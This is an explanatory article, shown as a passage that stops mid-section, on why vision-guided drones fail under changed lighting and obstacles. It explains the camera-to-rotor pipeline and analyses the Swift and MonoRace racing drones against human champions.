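# How vision-guided drones fail when the light or the obstacles change, and how machine vision differs from human object understanding

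## How a camera-guided drone works, and what can change around it

A camera-guided drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that steers using images from its own camera instead of a pilot. Such drones inspect power lines, survey crops, carry parcels and race. Cameras suit them because they cost and weigh little. The main alternative is lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light. In *Vision-Based Learning for Drones*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that lidar measures depth accurately but consider it too bulky and too draining on the battery for an agile drone. Satellite positioning is little use indoors. So a small drone that navigates by itself normally carries at least one camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a cheap sensor that measures acceleration and rotation.

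Camera-guided drones can fly very well in the conditions their engineers prepared them for, and the best racing drones have beaten human champions. The same drones may fail if the light, the ground or the obstacles change. The failure can start at different stages, which are easiest to see by following a single image from the lens to the rotors.

### One image, from lens to rotors

First comes the exposure. For a set time, often a few thousandths of a second, the sensor collects light, and the camera turns the total at each pixel into a number. Engel, Usenko and Cremers (2016), in *A Photometrically Calibrated Benchmark For Monocular Visual Odometry*, write this as

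I(x) = G(t · V(x) · B(x))

Here B(x) is the light arriving from the scene at image point x, V(x) is the fraction of that light the lens passes (lenses pass less towards the edges), t is the exposure time, and G is the camera's response curve.

Perception then turns the numbers into information that can guide flight. The geometric method needs no training. Software picks out corner-like patches in one frame, finds them in the next, and works out from their shift how the camera moved. *GNSS-denied geolocalization of UAVs by visual matching of onboard camera images* (2021) describes a typical version. The patches can belong to anything, so a window corner works as well as a piece of gravel, but a blank wall has no such patches to track. Robohub's *Self-supervised learning of visual appearance solves fundamental problems of optical flow* (2021) gives two reasons why image motion is also a poor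 guide to obstacles. A surface twice as far away, approached twice as fast, produces the same motion in the image, and an object straight ahead hardly moves in the image.

Learned vision is image processing by a neural network whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than hand-written rules. On a racing drone, the network might mark the corners of a gate. The software stores the gate's dimensions, so it can then use geometry to calculate the camera's position relative to the gate. Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Drone Racing*, call such networks the de facto standard for finding gates, but say that most of them can perform badly in surroundings missing from their training data.

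The next step is state estimation, which means working out the drone's position, orientation and speed from its sensors. *Visual-Inertial Odometry of Aerial Robots* (Scaramuzza and Zhang, 2019) gives the IMU's rate as about 1,000 readings a second, against roughly 100 images a second from a camera. The IMU also works as well in darkness as in daylight, but its errors accumulate because position comes from adding up acceleration twice. A constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by 5 centimetres after one second and 5 metres after ten.

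A Kalman filter is the usual way to combine the two sensors. It is a short calculation that repeats two steps for as long as the drone flies. The prediction step carries the last estimate forward with the IMU readings and widens its margin of error. The update step then moves the estimate part of the way towards what the camera measured:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

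P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction and R that of the measurement. Suppose the prediction puts the drone 10.0 metres from a gate, give or take 0.3, and the camera measures 10.4 metres, give or take 0.1. Then P is 0.09, R is 0.01, K is 0.9, and the new estimate is 10.36 metres. A real drone uses matrices to do the same for position, orientation, speed and the IMU's biases together. The weak point is R, which the engineer or the perception software has to supply. If a measurement is 2 metres off but its stated uncertainty is still 0.1 metres, the estimate moves 1.8 metres in the wrong direction. Engineers commonly add a test that rejects measurements too far from the prediction, which works better against a single bad frame than a long run of them.

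Combining an IMU with image features tracked by a camera is called visual-inertial odometry. It adds up movements, so it also drifts, but more slowly than an IMU alone. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how to correct this drift on a racing drone with one camera and a low-quality IMU. A learned detector found the gates, which were used to work out positions on the track, and a Kalman filter used those positions to correct the drifting estimate. The planner also chose paths that kept gates in view, though these were somewhat slower.

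The drone then has to decide what to do and act. In classical systems, software plans a path and a controller keeps the drone on it. Many newer drones replace both with a policy, a function that turns observations into control commands and is often a small neural network. According to Hanover and colleagues, these commands are typically a total thrust and a set of rotation rates, which a separate flight controller converts into a command for each rotor. A racing drone has tens of milliseconds for the whole process.

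### Separate parts or one network

A drone built this way is modular, meaning each part produces a result for the next that an engineer can inspect. Swift, the racing drone that first beat human champions, is an example. An end-to-end design uses a single neural network to turn pixels into commands, with no explicit position estimate or map in between. There are also intermediate designs, which *FLYINGTRUST* (2025) sorts by which blocks of the chain a network has replaced.

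The argument for end-to-end flight is that human-designed intermediate steps discard information and add errors of their own. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that classical components, once combined, cope poorly with compounding state-estimation errors, delay and sensor noise. But end-to-end models can be hard to train. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) notes that early ones needed a great deal of experience and had trouble linking an outcome to decisions made long before it. End-to-end policies now fly real drones at speed, whereas in 2023 Hanover and colleagues described end-to-end racing as confined to simulation. Even so, *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) finds that modular designs still dominate robotics, including agile flight.

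The difference matters to anyone investigating a failure. A modular drone records what the detector reported and where the filter placed the drone. If its policy receives only positions and speeds, shadows and bad light affect it only through errors in those estimates. In an end-to-end network, any change in the image can alter the commands, and the log may contain little besides images and commands.

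### How a policy learns

In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce the command an expert would give in each situation. The expert may be a human pilot or a planning program that has the exact position of every obstacle in a simulator. A small mistake takes the drone somewhere the expert never went, where the network has no examples to guide it and is more likely to make another mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard bound. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps, its loss can grow as εH², up to a ceiling of H. With one error per thousand steps and a flight of 100 steps, the loss could be on the order of 10 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. A well-known response is DAgger, the method introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online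 Learning* (2010). The learner flies, the expert labels the situations the learner got into, and the network is retrained with those examples added. The 2020 paper proves that no such scheme beats the H² growth in the worst case, although an ordinary flight may not resemble the worst case.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The designer writes a reward, for instance points for progress towards the next gate and a penalty for a crash, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. This takes an enormous amount of trial and error, so it happens mostly in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025). But no simulator is exact. Many of the faster ones leave out lens flare and rolling-shutter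 distortion, and model sensor noise as simple random scatter, although real noise varies with light, temperature and motion. A policy can even get a high score by exploiting an error in the simulated physics, which doesn't help it fly a real drone.

Sim-to-real transfer means using a policy learned in simulation on a physical robot. The most popular aid to it is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulation at random so that reality looks like one more variation. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) separates visual randomisation, of lighting, textures and backgrounds, from randomisation of the dynamics, such as mass and friction. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, training a detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures. It located real objects to within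 1.5 centimetres, even when they were surrounded by clutter and partly hidden. Domain randomisation covers only the variations that engineers thought to include in the simulator, over the range they chose.

### Why light matters

The light that reaches the lens from a surface is itself a product, of the illumination falling on the surface and the fraction that the surface reflects. Leaving the lens aside, and assuming a linear response, the exposure equation becomes

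pixel brightness ≈ illumination × reflectance × exposure,

clipped at the sensor's limits. A pixel above the upper limit reads as pure white however far above it the light was. Engel and colleagues had to leave overexposed pixels out of their calibration for this reason, since no calculation recovers the original brightness.

Full sun gives about 100,000 lux (the unit of illumination) and a room might have 300, a ratio of about 333, or 8.4 doublings. A linear 8-bit image has brightness levels from 1 to 255 above black, which is 8 doublings, so one exposure cannot capture even a single shade of grey in both sunlight and indoor light. Real scenes contain many shades. If the brightest surface reflects 80 per cent of the light and the darkest 5 per cent, the range grows by a factor of 16, to 12.4 doublings. Better sensors help only in part. Scaramuzza and Zhang put standard cameras at 60 decibels,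 a ratio of 1,000 to 1 or about 10 doublings. Event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of sending whole frames, reach 140 decibels, or about 23 doublings.

A camera can change its exposure. The calibration by Engel and colleagues used exposure times from 0.05 to 20 milliseconds, a factor of 400, which is just enough to cover the change from sunlight to indoor light. But each adjustment applies to the whole image, so it does not help when a sunlit doorway and a dim interior share the frame. Adjustment also takes time, and *Efficient Camera Exposure Control for Visual Odometry via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that if it is slow, a robot can be left with a long run of frames too bright or too dark to use.

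Long exposures cause motion blur. If the right exposure in the sun is 0.05 milliseconds, the room needs about 17. If the drone is turning at 200 degrees per second and its camera spreads 1,280 pixels over 98 degrees, a point smears over about a tenth of a pixel in the sun and more than 40 pixels in the room. Vibration from the propellers makes the blur worse. A short exposure avoids the blur but collects too little light. The number of photons reaching the sensor fluctuates by roughly its own square root, so 10,000 photons vary by 1 per cent, while 30 photons, about what remains after a 333-fold cut, vary by 18 per cent. Amplifying the signal also amplifies this fluctuation.

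Shadows and glare cause problems in daylight. A pixel's brightness depends on both the surface and the light falling on it, so a dark surface and a shaded one can produce the same pixel value. The edge of a shadow can also look like the edge of an object, and it moves with the sun. Glare is stray light that scatters inside the lens or bounces off a shiny surface. It adds brightness where the scene has none, which washes out faint contrasts and pushes pixels over the sensor's upper limit.

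### Changes of appearance, geometry and kind

The training distribution is the range of scenes, light and obstacles that a system met in training. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the conditions in use, and an input outside the training range is out of distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then flies at night. This is called covariate shift, because the inputs x have changed but the correct answer for each input, which they write as p(y | x), has not. In other cases the relation between input and answer changes, as when worn motors no longer respond to a command as they did when new. A shift can also come from a new route rather than a change in the world. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety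 Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions a car that takes a tunnel because its usual bridge is closed.

Changes around a drone can be sorted by how they affect the correct action. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes for robot arms partly in this way, and the approach also suits drones. A change of appearance, such as dusk or snow on the ground, alters the image but not the right path. A change of geometry moves or reshapes familiar things, so the right path changes too. An obstacle of a kind absent from training, such as a kite on a string, may require a response that none of the drone's training examples contained. Success with one sort of change is weak evidence of success with the others, so a policy trained under many simulated skies may still fail to avoid a kite.

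Some errors on strange-looking scenes occur without a distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can fail on inputs that belong to the training distribution but were too rare in the training sample for the model to learn them. A network may also rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not when conditions change.

### Four ways to fail

A crash report that blames "the vision system" may be describing any of four different things.

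1. The signal never reached the sensor.
2. The signal was there, and the software misread it.
3. The software read the scene correctly but had no way to represent, or respond to, what mattered.
4. The map or the procedure around the machine failed.

Diagnosing a missed obstacle starts with the raw image. If the obstacle lies in a patch of pixels clipped to white, more training cannot recover it, and the camera needs a different sensor, lens or exposure. If a person finds the obstacle at once in the same frame, the camera captured it, and the fault is more likely in the software. A person's failure to find it is weaker evidence that the camera missed it, because software can sometimes detect contrasts too faint to notice on a screen.

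When a drone has no way to respond to an obstacle, the resulting crash is easy to mistake for a vision error. Imagine a racing policy whose only inputs are the drone's own state and the position of the next gate. If someone leaves a ladder on the track, the camera records it sharply and the gate detector correctly classifies it as not a gate. The drone still flies into it, because the policy has no input through which the ladder could change its commands. More pictures of ladders would not help. If someone moves a gate overnight and nobody updates the stored map, the camera, network and policy may all work as designed, and the fault lies with whoever was responsible for the map.

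Several of these can occur in one flight, and an error in one part does not always make the drone crash. Sinha and colleagues argue for judging the whole robot rather than the accuracy of a single model, and the processing chain supports this. A drone can use its IMU to keep flying through half a second without a usable image. But it can hit a wall because of a false measurement that was assigned high confidence, even if the frame was sharp and well lit.

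## The Swift racing drone and its dependence on familiar light

In June 2022 a drone called Swift raced three champion pilots in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, near Zurich, and won 15 of 25 races. Its builders, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues from the University of Zurich and Intel, published the result in *Nature* in August 2023, in a paper titled *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. They write that, to their knowledge, this was the first time an autonomous mobile robot reached world-champion level in a real competitive sport. They also warn that Swift could fail if the track looked different from how it looked in training.

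### The races

A professional racing pilot from outside the team designed the track. It had seven square gates in a space 30 metres long, 30 wide and 8 high, and a lap was 75 metres. The hardest part was the split-S, in which a drone flies through a high gate, rolls over and dives back through a second gate below it.

The pilots were Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; Thomas Bitmatta, two-time winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion. Each had a week to practise on the track. They steered by watching video from the drone's camera in a headset. Their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift, with ballast in place of its computer and camera. Two drones started together, and the first to complete three laps won. Anyone who crashed could continue if the drone could still fly.

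| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best race time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second ahead of Vanover's. The score alone is weak evidence that Swift was the better racer, because a racer exactly as good as its opponents would win 15 or more of 25 races about a fifth of the time. The lap times are stronger evidence of its speed. Over the whole week, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded 483 laps by Swift with a median of 5.52 seconds, while the pilots' medians ranged from 5.76 to 6.80 seconds. This comparison slightly favors Swift, because it always flew for speed, while the pilots decided lap by lap whether to do so.

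Of Swift's ten losses, four came from colliding with the opponent, four from colliding with a gate, and two from being slower. Its main weakness was therefore crashing, which a faster policy would not have fixed. Kaufmann and colleagues do not say what caused the individual gate collisions, so we cannot attribute them to light, blur or an overly tight racing line.

### From camera to command

Swift is modular, and most of its perception serves to locate the drone on the track. Its stereo camera, an Intel RealSense T265, has built-in visual-inertial odometry that produces an estimate 100 times a second. At racing speed the images blur, the software loses the features it was tracking, and the position estimate drifts badly.

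The software uses the gates to correct the drift. Thirty times a second, a neural network processes a greyscale image, shrunk to 384 by 384 pixels, and marks the corners of every visible gate. It was trained on tens of thousands of images in which Kaufmann had marked the gates by hand, according to Michigan Public's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023). The software uses the corners to calculate the drone's position relative to each gate. It then assumes that each gate is the closest one on its stored map, which gives the drone's position on the track. A Kalman filter uses that position to estimate the odometry's drift, which the software subtracts.

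The filter also needs R, the uncertainty of each gate measurement. Swift's software estimates R by shifting the detected corners slightly 20 times and measuring how much the calculated position moves. This gives less weight to a distant gate, where a one-pixel error changes the calculated position more. But the size of the shifts comes from the detector's average error, which is the same for every frame. If glare made the detector less accurate, this calculation would not raise R, and the filter would give the bad measurements too much weight.

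The control policy is a small network with two layers of 128 units each. It receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and four for its own previous command. It was trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator, with extra reward for keeping the next gate in view and for smooth commands. The first round of training took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

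None of those 31 numbers describes another drone, so better vision alone could not have prevented the four collisions with opponents. The published results don't show who hit whom, so some of the collisions may have been the pilot's fault. The numbers also don't include the light, so a change in light affects the policy through errors in its estimates, and the team had prepared it for a particular set of errors.

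### Error models from 50 seconds of flight

A policy trained with perfect position estimates flies poorly when the estimates drift. Adding random noise in the simulator imitates drift poorly, because random noise largely averages out over a few frames, whereas a drifting estimate that is 30 centimetres off now will probably still be about 30 centimetres off a tenth of a second later.

Kaufmann and colleagues therefore measured the errors on the real track. An early version of the policy flew the course three times, about 50 seconds in all, steering by motion capture, a set of external cameras that tracks a drone very accurately. The onboard system recorded its own estimates during these flights, and the error was the difference between those estimates and the motion-capture measurements.

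They fitted these errors with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby measurements and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. Nine Gaussian processes modeled the errors in position, velocity and orientation, each as a function of the drone's true state. The simulator could draw any number of realistic drift histories from them. A second model corrected the simulated physics, using the average of the five most similar moments in the recordings. They then trained the policy for another 20 million steps with both models in place and left the gate detector unchanged.

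Training with the errors in its position estimates made Swift fast. Suppose the estimate usually puts the drone 30 centimetres too far left after one turn but is nearly exact at the next gate. A policy trained with those errors can correct for the offset after the turn and fly close to the edge of the gate. A policy trained without them would have to leave a wide margin everywhere or risk hitting something.

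The model predicts errors from the drone's position, speed and tilt, which also determine what the camera sees on a fixed track as long as the scene stays the same. If sunlight falls on a wall that was in shade during the recordings, the odometry may track different features there and drift differently. The policy would then correct for an error that no longer occurs and make no allowance for the new one. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the errors as specific to the environment, drone, track and sensors.

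The researchers tested the error models by comparing Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained without errors, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. With perfect position estimates and simple physics, all four completed the course, and the conventional controller was the quickest. With the measured errors or more realistic aerodynamics, none of the three alternatives finished a lap, while Swift finished in every setting and lost little time.

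Kaufmann and colleagues concede that the comparison was not entirely fair because only Swift had used real data. They repeated part of it with the perception error model available to all the systems. The alternatives improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably. In both versions, though, the simulated errors came from the same model that Swift had trained with. The result is good evidence for training on the kinds of errors a drone will face, but it can't show what happens when the errors differ from those in training, as they might on a brighter day.

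### How fair was the race against people?

Swift had inertial data that the pilots lacked. Pilots stand beside the track and cannot feel the drone's accelerations, so they have to rely on the video alone.

Swift also reacted faster. Kaufmann and colleagues put its delay from sensing to command at 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. The human figure comes from an earlier experiment. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, had 21 experienced pilots fly in a simulator and measured the lag between a shift in their gaze and a matching change in the direction of thrust, which is not quite the same as a computer's processing delay. The pilots also looked ahead, first fixing on a gate about 1.5 seconds before reaching it, which makes a 220-millisecond delay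 less of a handicap than it sounds. At the start of the real races, where nobody could anticipate the signal, Swift left the podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average than the human pilots. That would account for about a quarter of the gap between its best race and Vanover's.

The pilots' cameras took 120 frames a second, while Swift's took 30. At 20 metres per second, Swift flew 67 centimetres between images and a pilot's drone flew 17.

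Both sides prepared on the track. Kaufmann and colleagues liken fitting their physics model to a pilot's practice on a particular course, which seems reasonable, but the pilots also brought many skills they had not learned that week. They could hit something at full speed and, if the drone still worked, fly on to the finish. Swift could not, because a simulated crash ended the attempt in training, so the policy never practised what to do afterwards. Leonard Bauersfeld of the Zurich team told Michigan Public that when a rival bumps Swift, "it has no idea how to handle this and crashes". The pilots could also slow down to protect a lead, whereas Swift flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind.

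Swift gained time on the human pilots in tight turns. The pilots turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did, perhaps out of habit. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to fly some manoeuvres without facing the next gate, relying on inertial data and on visual features in the surroundings. If so, Swift depended on the familiar appearance of the hangar's walls and floor as well as the gates.

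### "Too much light in the room"

Kaufmann and colleagues write that human pilots cope with changes in conditions such as illumination, which can considerably alter how a track looks, but that Swift's perception depends on the surroundings looking as they did in training. If they look different, the system can fail.

The University of Zurich's press release, *Challenge Accepted*, goes further, reporting that the drone did fail when conditions differed from its training, and gives "too much light in the room" as an example. It does not specify how bright the room was, how many flights failed or which part of the system went wrong. The *Nature* paper does not report failure rates at different light levels. The team also did not test the human pilots under altered light, so the claim that they would have coped, though very plausible, rests on general experience of the sport.

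Failure in bright light is slightly surprising, since bright rooms allow short exposures with little blur. Overexposure may have erased the gate corners from the images, or the detector may have missed visible corners because few of its training images looked similar. Or the detector may have worked while the odometry drifted in a way the policy had not trained for. The published accounts include no analysis of a bright-light failure that would show which explanation is correct.

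An earlier drone from the same laboratory suggests that this kind of gate detector can tolerate changes in light. *AlphaPilot* (Foehn, Brescianini and colleagues, 2021) reports that the detector on which Swift's was based found gates accurately at 2 to 17 metres even when the illumination changed strongly, though it gives no separate error rate for those cases. That drone was much slower than Swift. Its top speed was 8 metres per second, at which it completed the course in 60 per cent of attempts. Foehn and colleagues attribute crashes at higher speeds to the odometry losing track while no gate was in view. Swift's detector may not have been the weak point in bright light either, but the published evidence is not enough to tell.

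Kaufmann and colleagues propose training both the gate detector and the perception error model in diverse conditions. This addresses errors in gate detection and a policy trained for the wrong drift, but it would not help with overexposure. It also requires more labelled images for the detector and, for the error model, more flights under motion capture in each kind of light. The drone may also have to fly more slowly, because a policy that must allow for the drift of several lighting conditions, with no input indicating which one is present, would probably have to leave wider margins at the gates.

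Guido de Croon, a drone researcher at Delft University of Technology, raised the same problem in a *Nature* commentary accompanying the paper. He wrote that a drone would have to handle changing light, wind, less clearly defined gates and other drones to beat people in any racing environment. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarises his conclusion that the technology needed further development in more realistic and varied surroundings.

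Qiao, Ramasamy and colleagues (2024) developed a gate detector for changing light in *Continual Learning for Robust Gate Detection under Dynamic Lighting*. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Swift's track in a hangar with sunlight coming through the windows and retrained their corner detector on images of the new site. Their drone then averaged 6.02 seconds a lap, compared with 5.80 for a human champion. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that De Croon's group won a race against champions in 2025 in a hall without motion capture.

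## The MonoRace drone and the 2026 race in Abu Dhabi

Swift raced in a hangar where its builders could measure its errors with motion capture. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League organised a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and banned external tracking at every stage. They also chose the hall, laid out the track and supplied the drones. The winner was MonoRace, a system from De Croon's laboratory at Delft that flies with one camera and an IMU.

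Popular Science presents MonoRace as an attempt to improve on Swift, which performed worse when the lighting changed. The Delft team trained MonoRace's gate detector for changed light but published no measurement of how well it works under those conditions. The disturbance the team documented best came from a badly placed camera cable.

### The races of April 2025

The races took place on 11 and 12 April 2025. Popular Science puts them in November, but the organisers' press release, carried in MEA Tech Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* (2025), is dated 16 April, so November is wrong. TU Delft's announcement gives "Saturday, April 14", but 14 April was a Monday. *Science Robotics* published the paper on MonoRace on 14 October 2026.

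The track was in a hall 100 metres long and 30 metres wide. It had 11 square gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. A run was two laps of about 170 metres each. MonoRace won the main event, a time trial for autonomous drones, and then entered a knockout against human pilots.

| Round | Opponent | MonoRace's time | Opponent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | Vicent | 17.18 s | none |
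| Semi-final | Killian Rousseau | 16.59 s | none |
| Final | Yuki | none | none |

These are the organisers' times. Bahnam and colleagues use the semi-final time from the drone's own log, 16.56 seconds. They put its top speed at 28.23 metres per second, or about 102 kilometres per hour. The fastest human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds, in a race between the two losing semi-finalists.

MonoRace's three opponents were all former world champions, and none of them has a finishing time. The results table marks each with a cross, which evidently means that the drone did not finish. The Korean team of Azhari and colleagues also has a cross, and by its own account it passed 8 of the 22 gates. In the final, both MonoRace and its opponent have a cross, and Bahnam and colleagues do not explain how the organisers chose the winner. The press release, as quoted in UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence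 Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*, says that MonoRace "outpaced" the top human pilot. That would fit a rule that whoever gets further wins, but it doesn't establish that the race had such a rule. The evidence for MonoRace's speed therefore comes from its other runs.

Flying faster also made the drone less reliable. The team trained several control networks during the competition and named each after its best time in seconds. M17, which won the time trial, finished five of its seven flights, while the slower M23 finished 38 of 43.

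### Finding the drone's position from the gates

MonoRace only has to recognise gates. Unlike Swift, it doesn't use visual-inertial odometry, so it doesn't track texture on the walls or floor. Matte curtains without usable features surrounded the arena in Abu Dhabi, so there was little to track anyway.

The drone also has to know where the gates stand. Its software compares the camera view with a stored map of the gates, and teams had track maps in advance, according to MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by one of the Czech competitors. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* mistakenly reports that the drone flew without a preloaded map.

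The camera takes 90 images a second. The software uses the drone's estimated position to predict where the next gates will appear, then cuts out a window of 384 by 384 pixels around them. It shrinks the image first only if the gates are too large for the window, so distant gates keep their full resolution. On the three fastest successful flights, this method found 36 per cent more gate corners than shrinking every image would have.

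A neural network called GateNet then marks the pixels in the window that belong to a gate. The remaining steps use hand-written geometry. An algorithm fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area and extends them until they cross, and each crossing is a candidate corner. This locates corners precisely even where blur has rounded the marked area or part of it is missing.

Some candidate corners are false, so the software compares them with the corners it predicted. It looks for a single combination of shift, rotation and scaling that moves the predicted corners onto the detected ones, and discards any candidate that doesn't fit. It then calculates the drone's position from the remaining corners and the map. In the semi-final against Rousseau, which was MonoRace's best run, the software found enough corners for this in 963 of 1,620 frames, leaving about two frames in five without a position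 measurement.

A Kalman filter combines the measurements with the IMU readings. It assigns each position measurement an uncertainty σ from a formula:

σ² = 0.02 × d² / (N_c² × N_g)

Here d is the distance to the gate in metres, N_c is the number of corners found, and N_g is the number of gates they belong to. For a single gate 5 metres away, σ is about 18 centimetres with four corners and about 9 with all eight (four inner, four outer). If bad light hides some corners, σ rises and the filter gives the measurement less weight. But σ stays the same if bad light only shifts the detected corners, so the filter gives the measurement too much weight, as Swift's would.

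The filter also rejects any measurement further from its prediction than 4 × N_c × s, where N_c is the number of corners the software found and s is the filter's uncertainty about the drone's position. With four corners and an s of 5 centimetres, the limit is 80 centimetres, so the filter rejects very large errors but accepts an error of 30 centimetres.

The last stage is a control network with three layers of 64 units. It receives 24 numbers describing the drone's estimated state and the next gates, and it sends commands directly to the four motors 500 times a second. The team trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator without images, varying the simulated physics, such as drag and motor strength, by up to about half. Because the network receives no images, light can affect it only through errors in the estimated state, as with Swift.

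The two teams prepared for those errors differently. Kaufmann and colleagues measured Swift's errors and trained its policy with them, whereas MonoRace's control network was trained as if the estimate were exact. Narrow gates in the simulator partly make up for this. In training, the drone was a single point that had to pass through an opening 40 to 55 centimetres wide, depending on the network. On the same path, a real drone about 30 centimetres across, flying level through a 1.5-metre gate, has 33 to 40 centimetres to spare on each side. This margin absorbs small errors whatever their cause, so it doesn't depend on the hall looking as it did when someone measured the errors. But larger errors can exceed the margin, and the simulator was little help in predicting when they would. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated lap times predicted real ones well but simulated crash rates did not,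 because the simulator left out the vision system's errors.

The camera's flexible mount shifted after knocks and repairs, so the team also needed a way to check the camera's angle without motion capture. An error of 2 degrees makes a gate 5 metres away appear about 17 centimetres out of place, which is half the spare room. After a crash, they flew the track with one of the safer networks, projected the mapped gates into the recorded images, and adjusted the assumed angle until the projections best covered the gates GateNet had marked. In ten simulated trials, this method left average errors below one degree.

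### Imitating changed light with 4,000 images

GateNet's training set contained 500 hand-labelled real images and 3,500 synthetic ones. Software made each synthetic image by randomly scaling, rotating and warping a picture of a gate, then pasting it onto a photograph of a place such as a warehouse, car park or empty hall. Because the software placed the gate, it could label the gate's pixels automatically.

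To imitate different lighting, the team randomly shifted hue (which colour), saturation (how vivid) and value (how bright). In the synthetic images, it shifted the gate and the background separately, which could also change the contrast between them. For example, if the gate has a brightness of 200 and the wall behind it 100, halving the brightness of the whole image leaves the gate twice as bright as the wall. Halving only the gate's brightness makes the two equal, as might happen when a gate stands in front of a sunlit window. Training only on whole-image shifts would not cover such cases. The team also added brightness gradients across the image, motion blur and random noise.

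These changes imitate only some of the effects of light. A brightness gradient is a poor substitute for a hard-edged shadow across one side of a gate, and none of the changes produces a streak of glare. Darkening a well-exposed photograph also leaves in detail that a camera in a dark hall would not have recorded, and added noise hides only some of it.

We don't know how much the colour shifts helped. Bahnam and colleagues report no comparison of GateNet trained with and without them, and no error rates at different light levels. They write that the varied images help the robot operate in new environments without further labelling. The win in Abu Dhabi is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence about light because the competition used one hall, where Azhari and colleagues say the teams had practised for ten days beforehand, usually for 30 to 60 minutes a day each.

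Their own experience suggests that random brightness changes may not be enough. They trained their detector on hand-labelled images from various tracks, with random changes of contrast and brightness, and it was still unreliable at first in the competition hall. They say this was because the hall looked very different from their training tracks, and because they had set a short exposure to reduce blur for the odometry, which made the images darker and the gates harder to detect. They kept adding images from the hall, which brought the training set to 2,000, retuned the system until it worked, and finished third in the time trial with 36.8 seconds. Since both problems were present at once, we can't tell from their account how much of the trouble came from darkness alone.

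### Exposure set by hand

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi dealt with light partly by adjusting the camera for each venue. This is the team, Bosello and colleagues, that rebuilt Swift's track in a sunlit hangar and published the results in October 2025. They used a fixed exposure time and a fixed gain (the electronic amplification of the signal), tuning both by hand until the images were bright enough with little blur. Azhari and colleagues fixed the same two settings to keep the brightness consistent, because automatic exposure can make the same patch of wall look brighter or darker from one frame to the next. However, a fixed setting suits only a limited range of light.

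The hangar tests had to run at all hours of the day. Over 45 laps, the drone's lap times had a standard deviation of only 0.06 seconds. Its opponent, the South Korean world champion MinChan Kim, was faster on average, but his lap times had a standard deviation of 0.40 seconds. Bosello and colleagues do not break the laps down by time of day, so we can't tell how much the light changed between the drone's laps.

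They later demonstrated the system publicly at the robotics conference IROS 2024 and at the 2024 Abu Dhabi Formula 1 Grand Prix, where it had to fly in outdoor light. It needed only 80 more images to fine-tune the detector, plus new flight paths and new exposure and gain settings. At these events the drone outperformed a professional pilot, Krutharth M. C., whom it had also beaten in the laboratory.

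Bosello and colleagues describe their system as resilient to multiple lighting conditions. That seems fair for a race, where engineers can look at the hall beforehand and adjust the camera. But the engineers did much of the adapting, and their work would not help a drone that flew from a dim room into sunlight. Still, the small number of images is encouraging. If 80 images and a new camera setting are enough for a new venue, the detector had probably already learned most of what it needed to detect gates.

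### Half the frames corrupted

The disturbance that MonoRace's team recorded in detail came from inside the drone. The organisers had connected the camera with long cables, which bent under hard acceleration and sometimes touched other electronics. The resulting interference left purple bars across the images, shifted parts of them vertically, and filled the top with pixels from an earlier frame.

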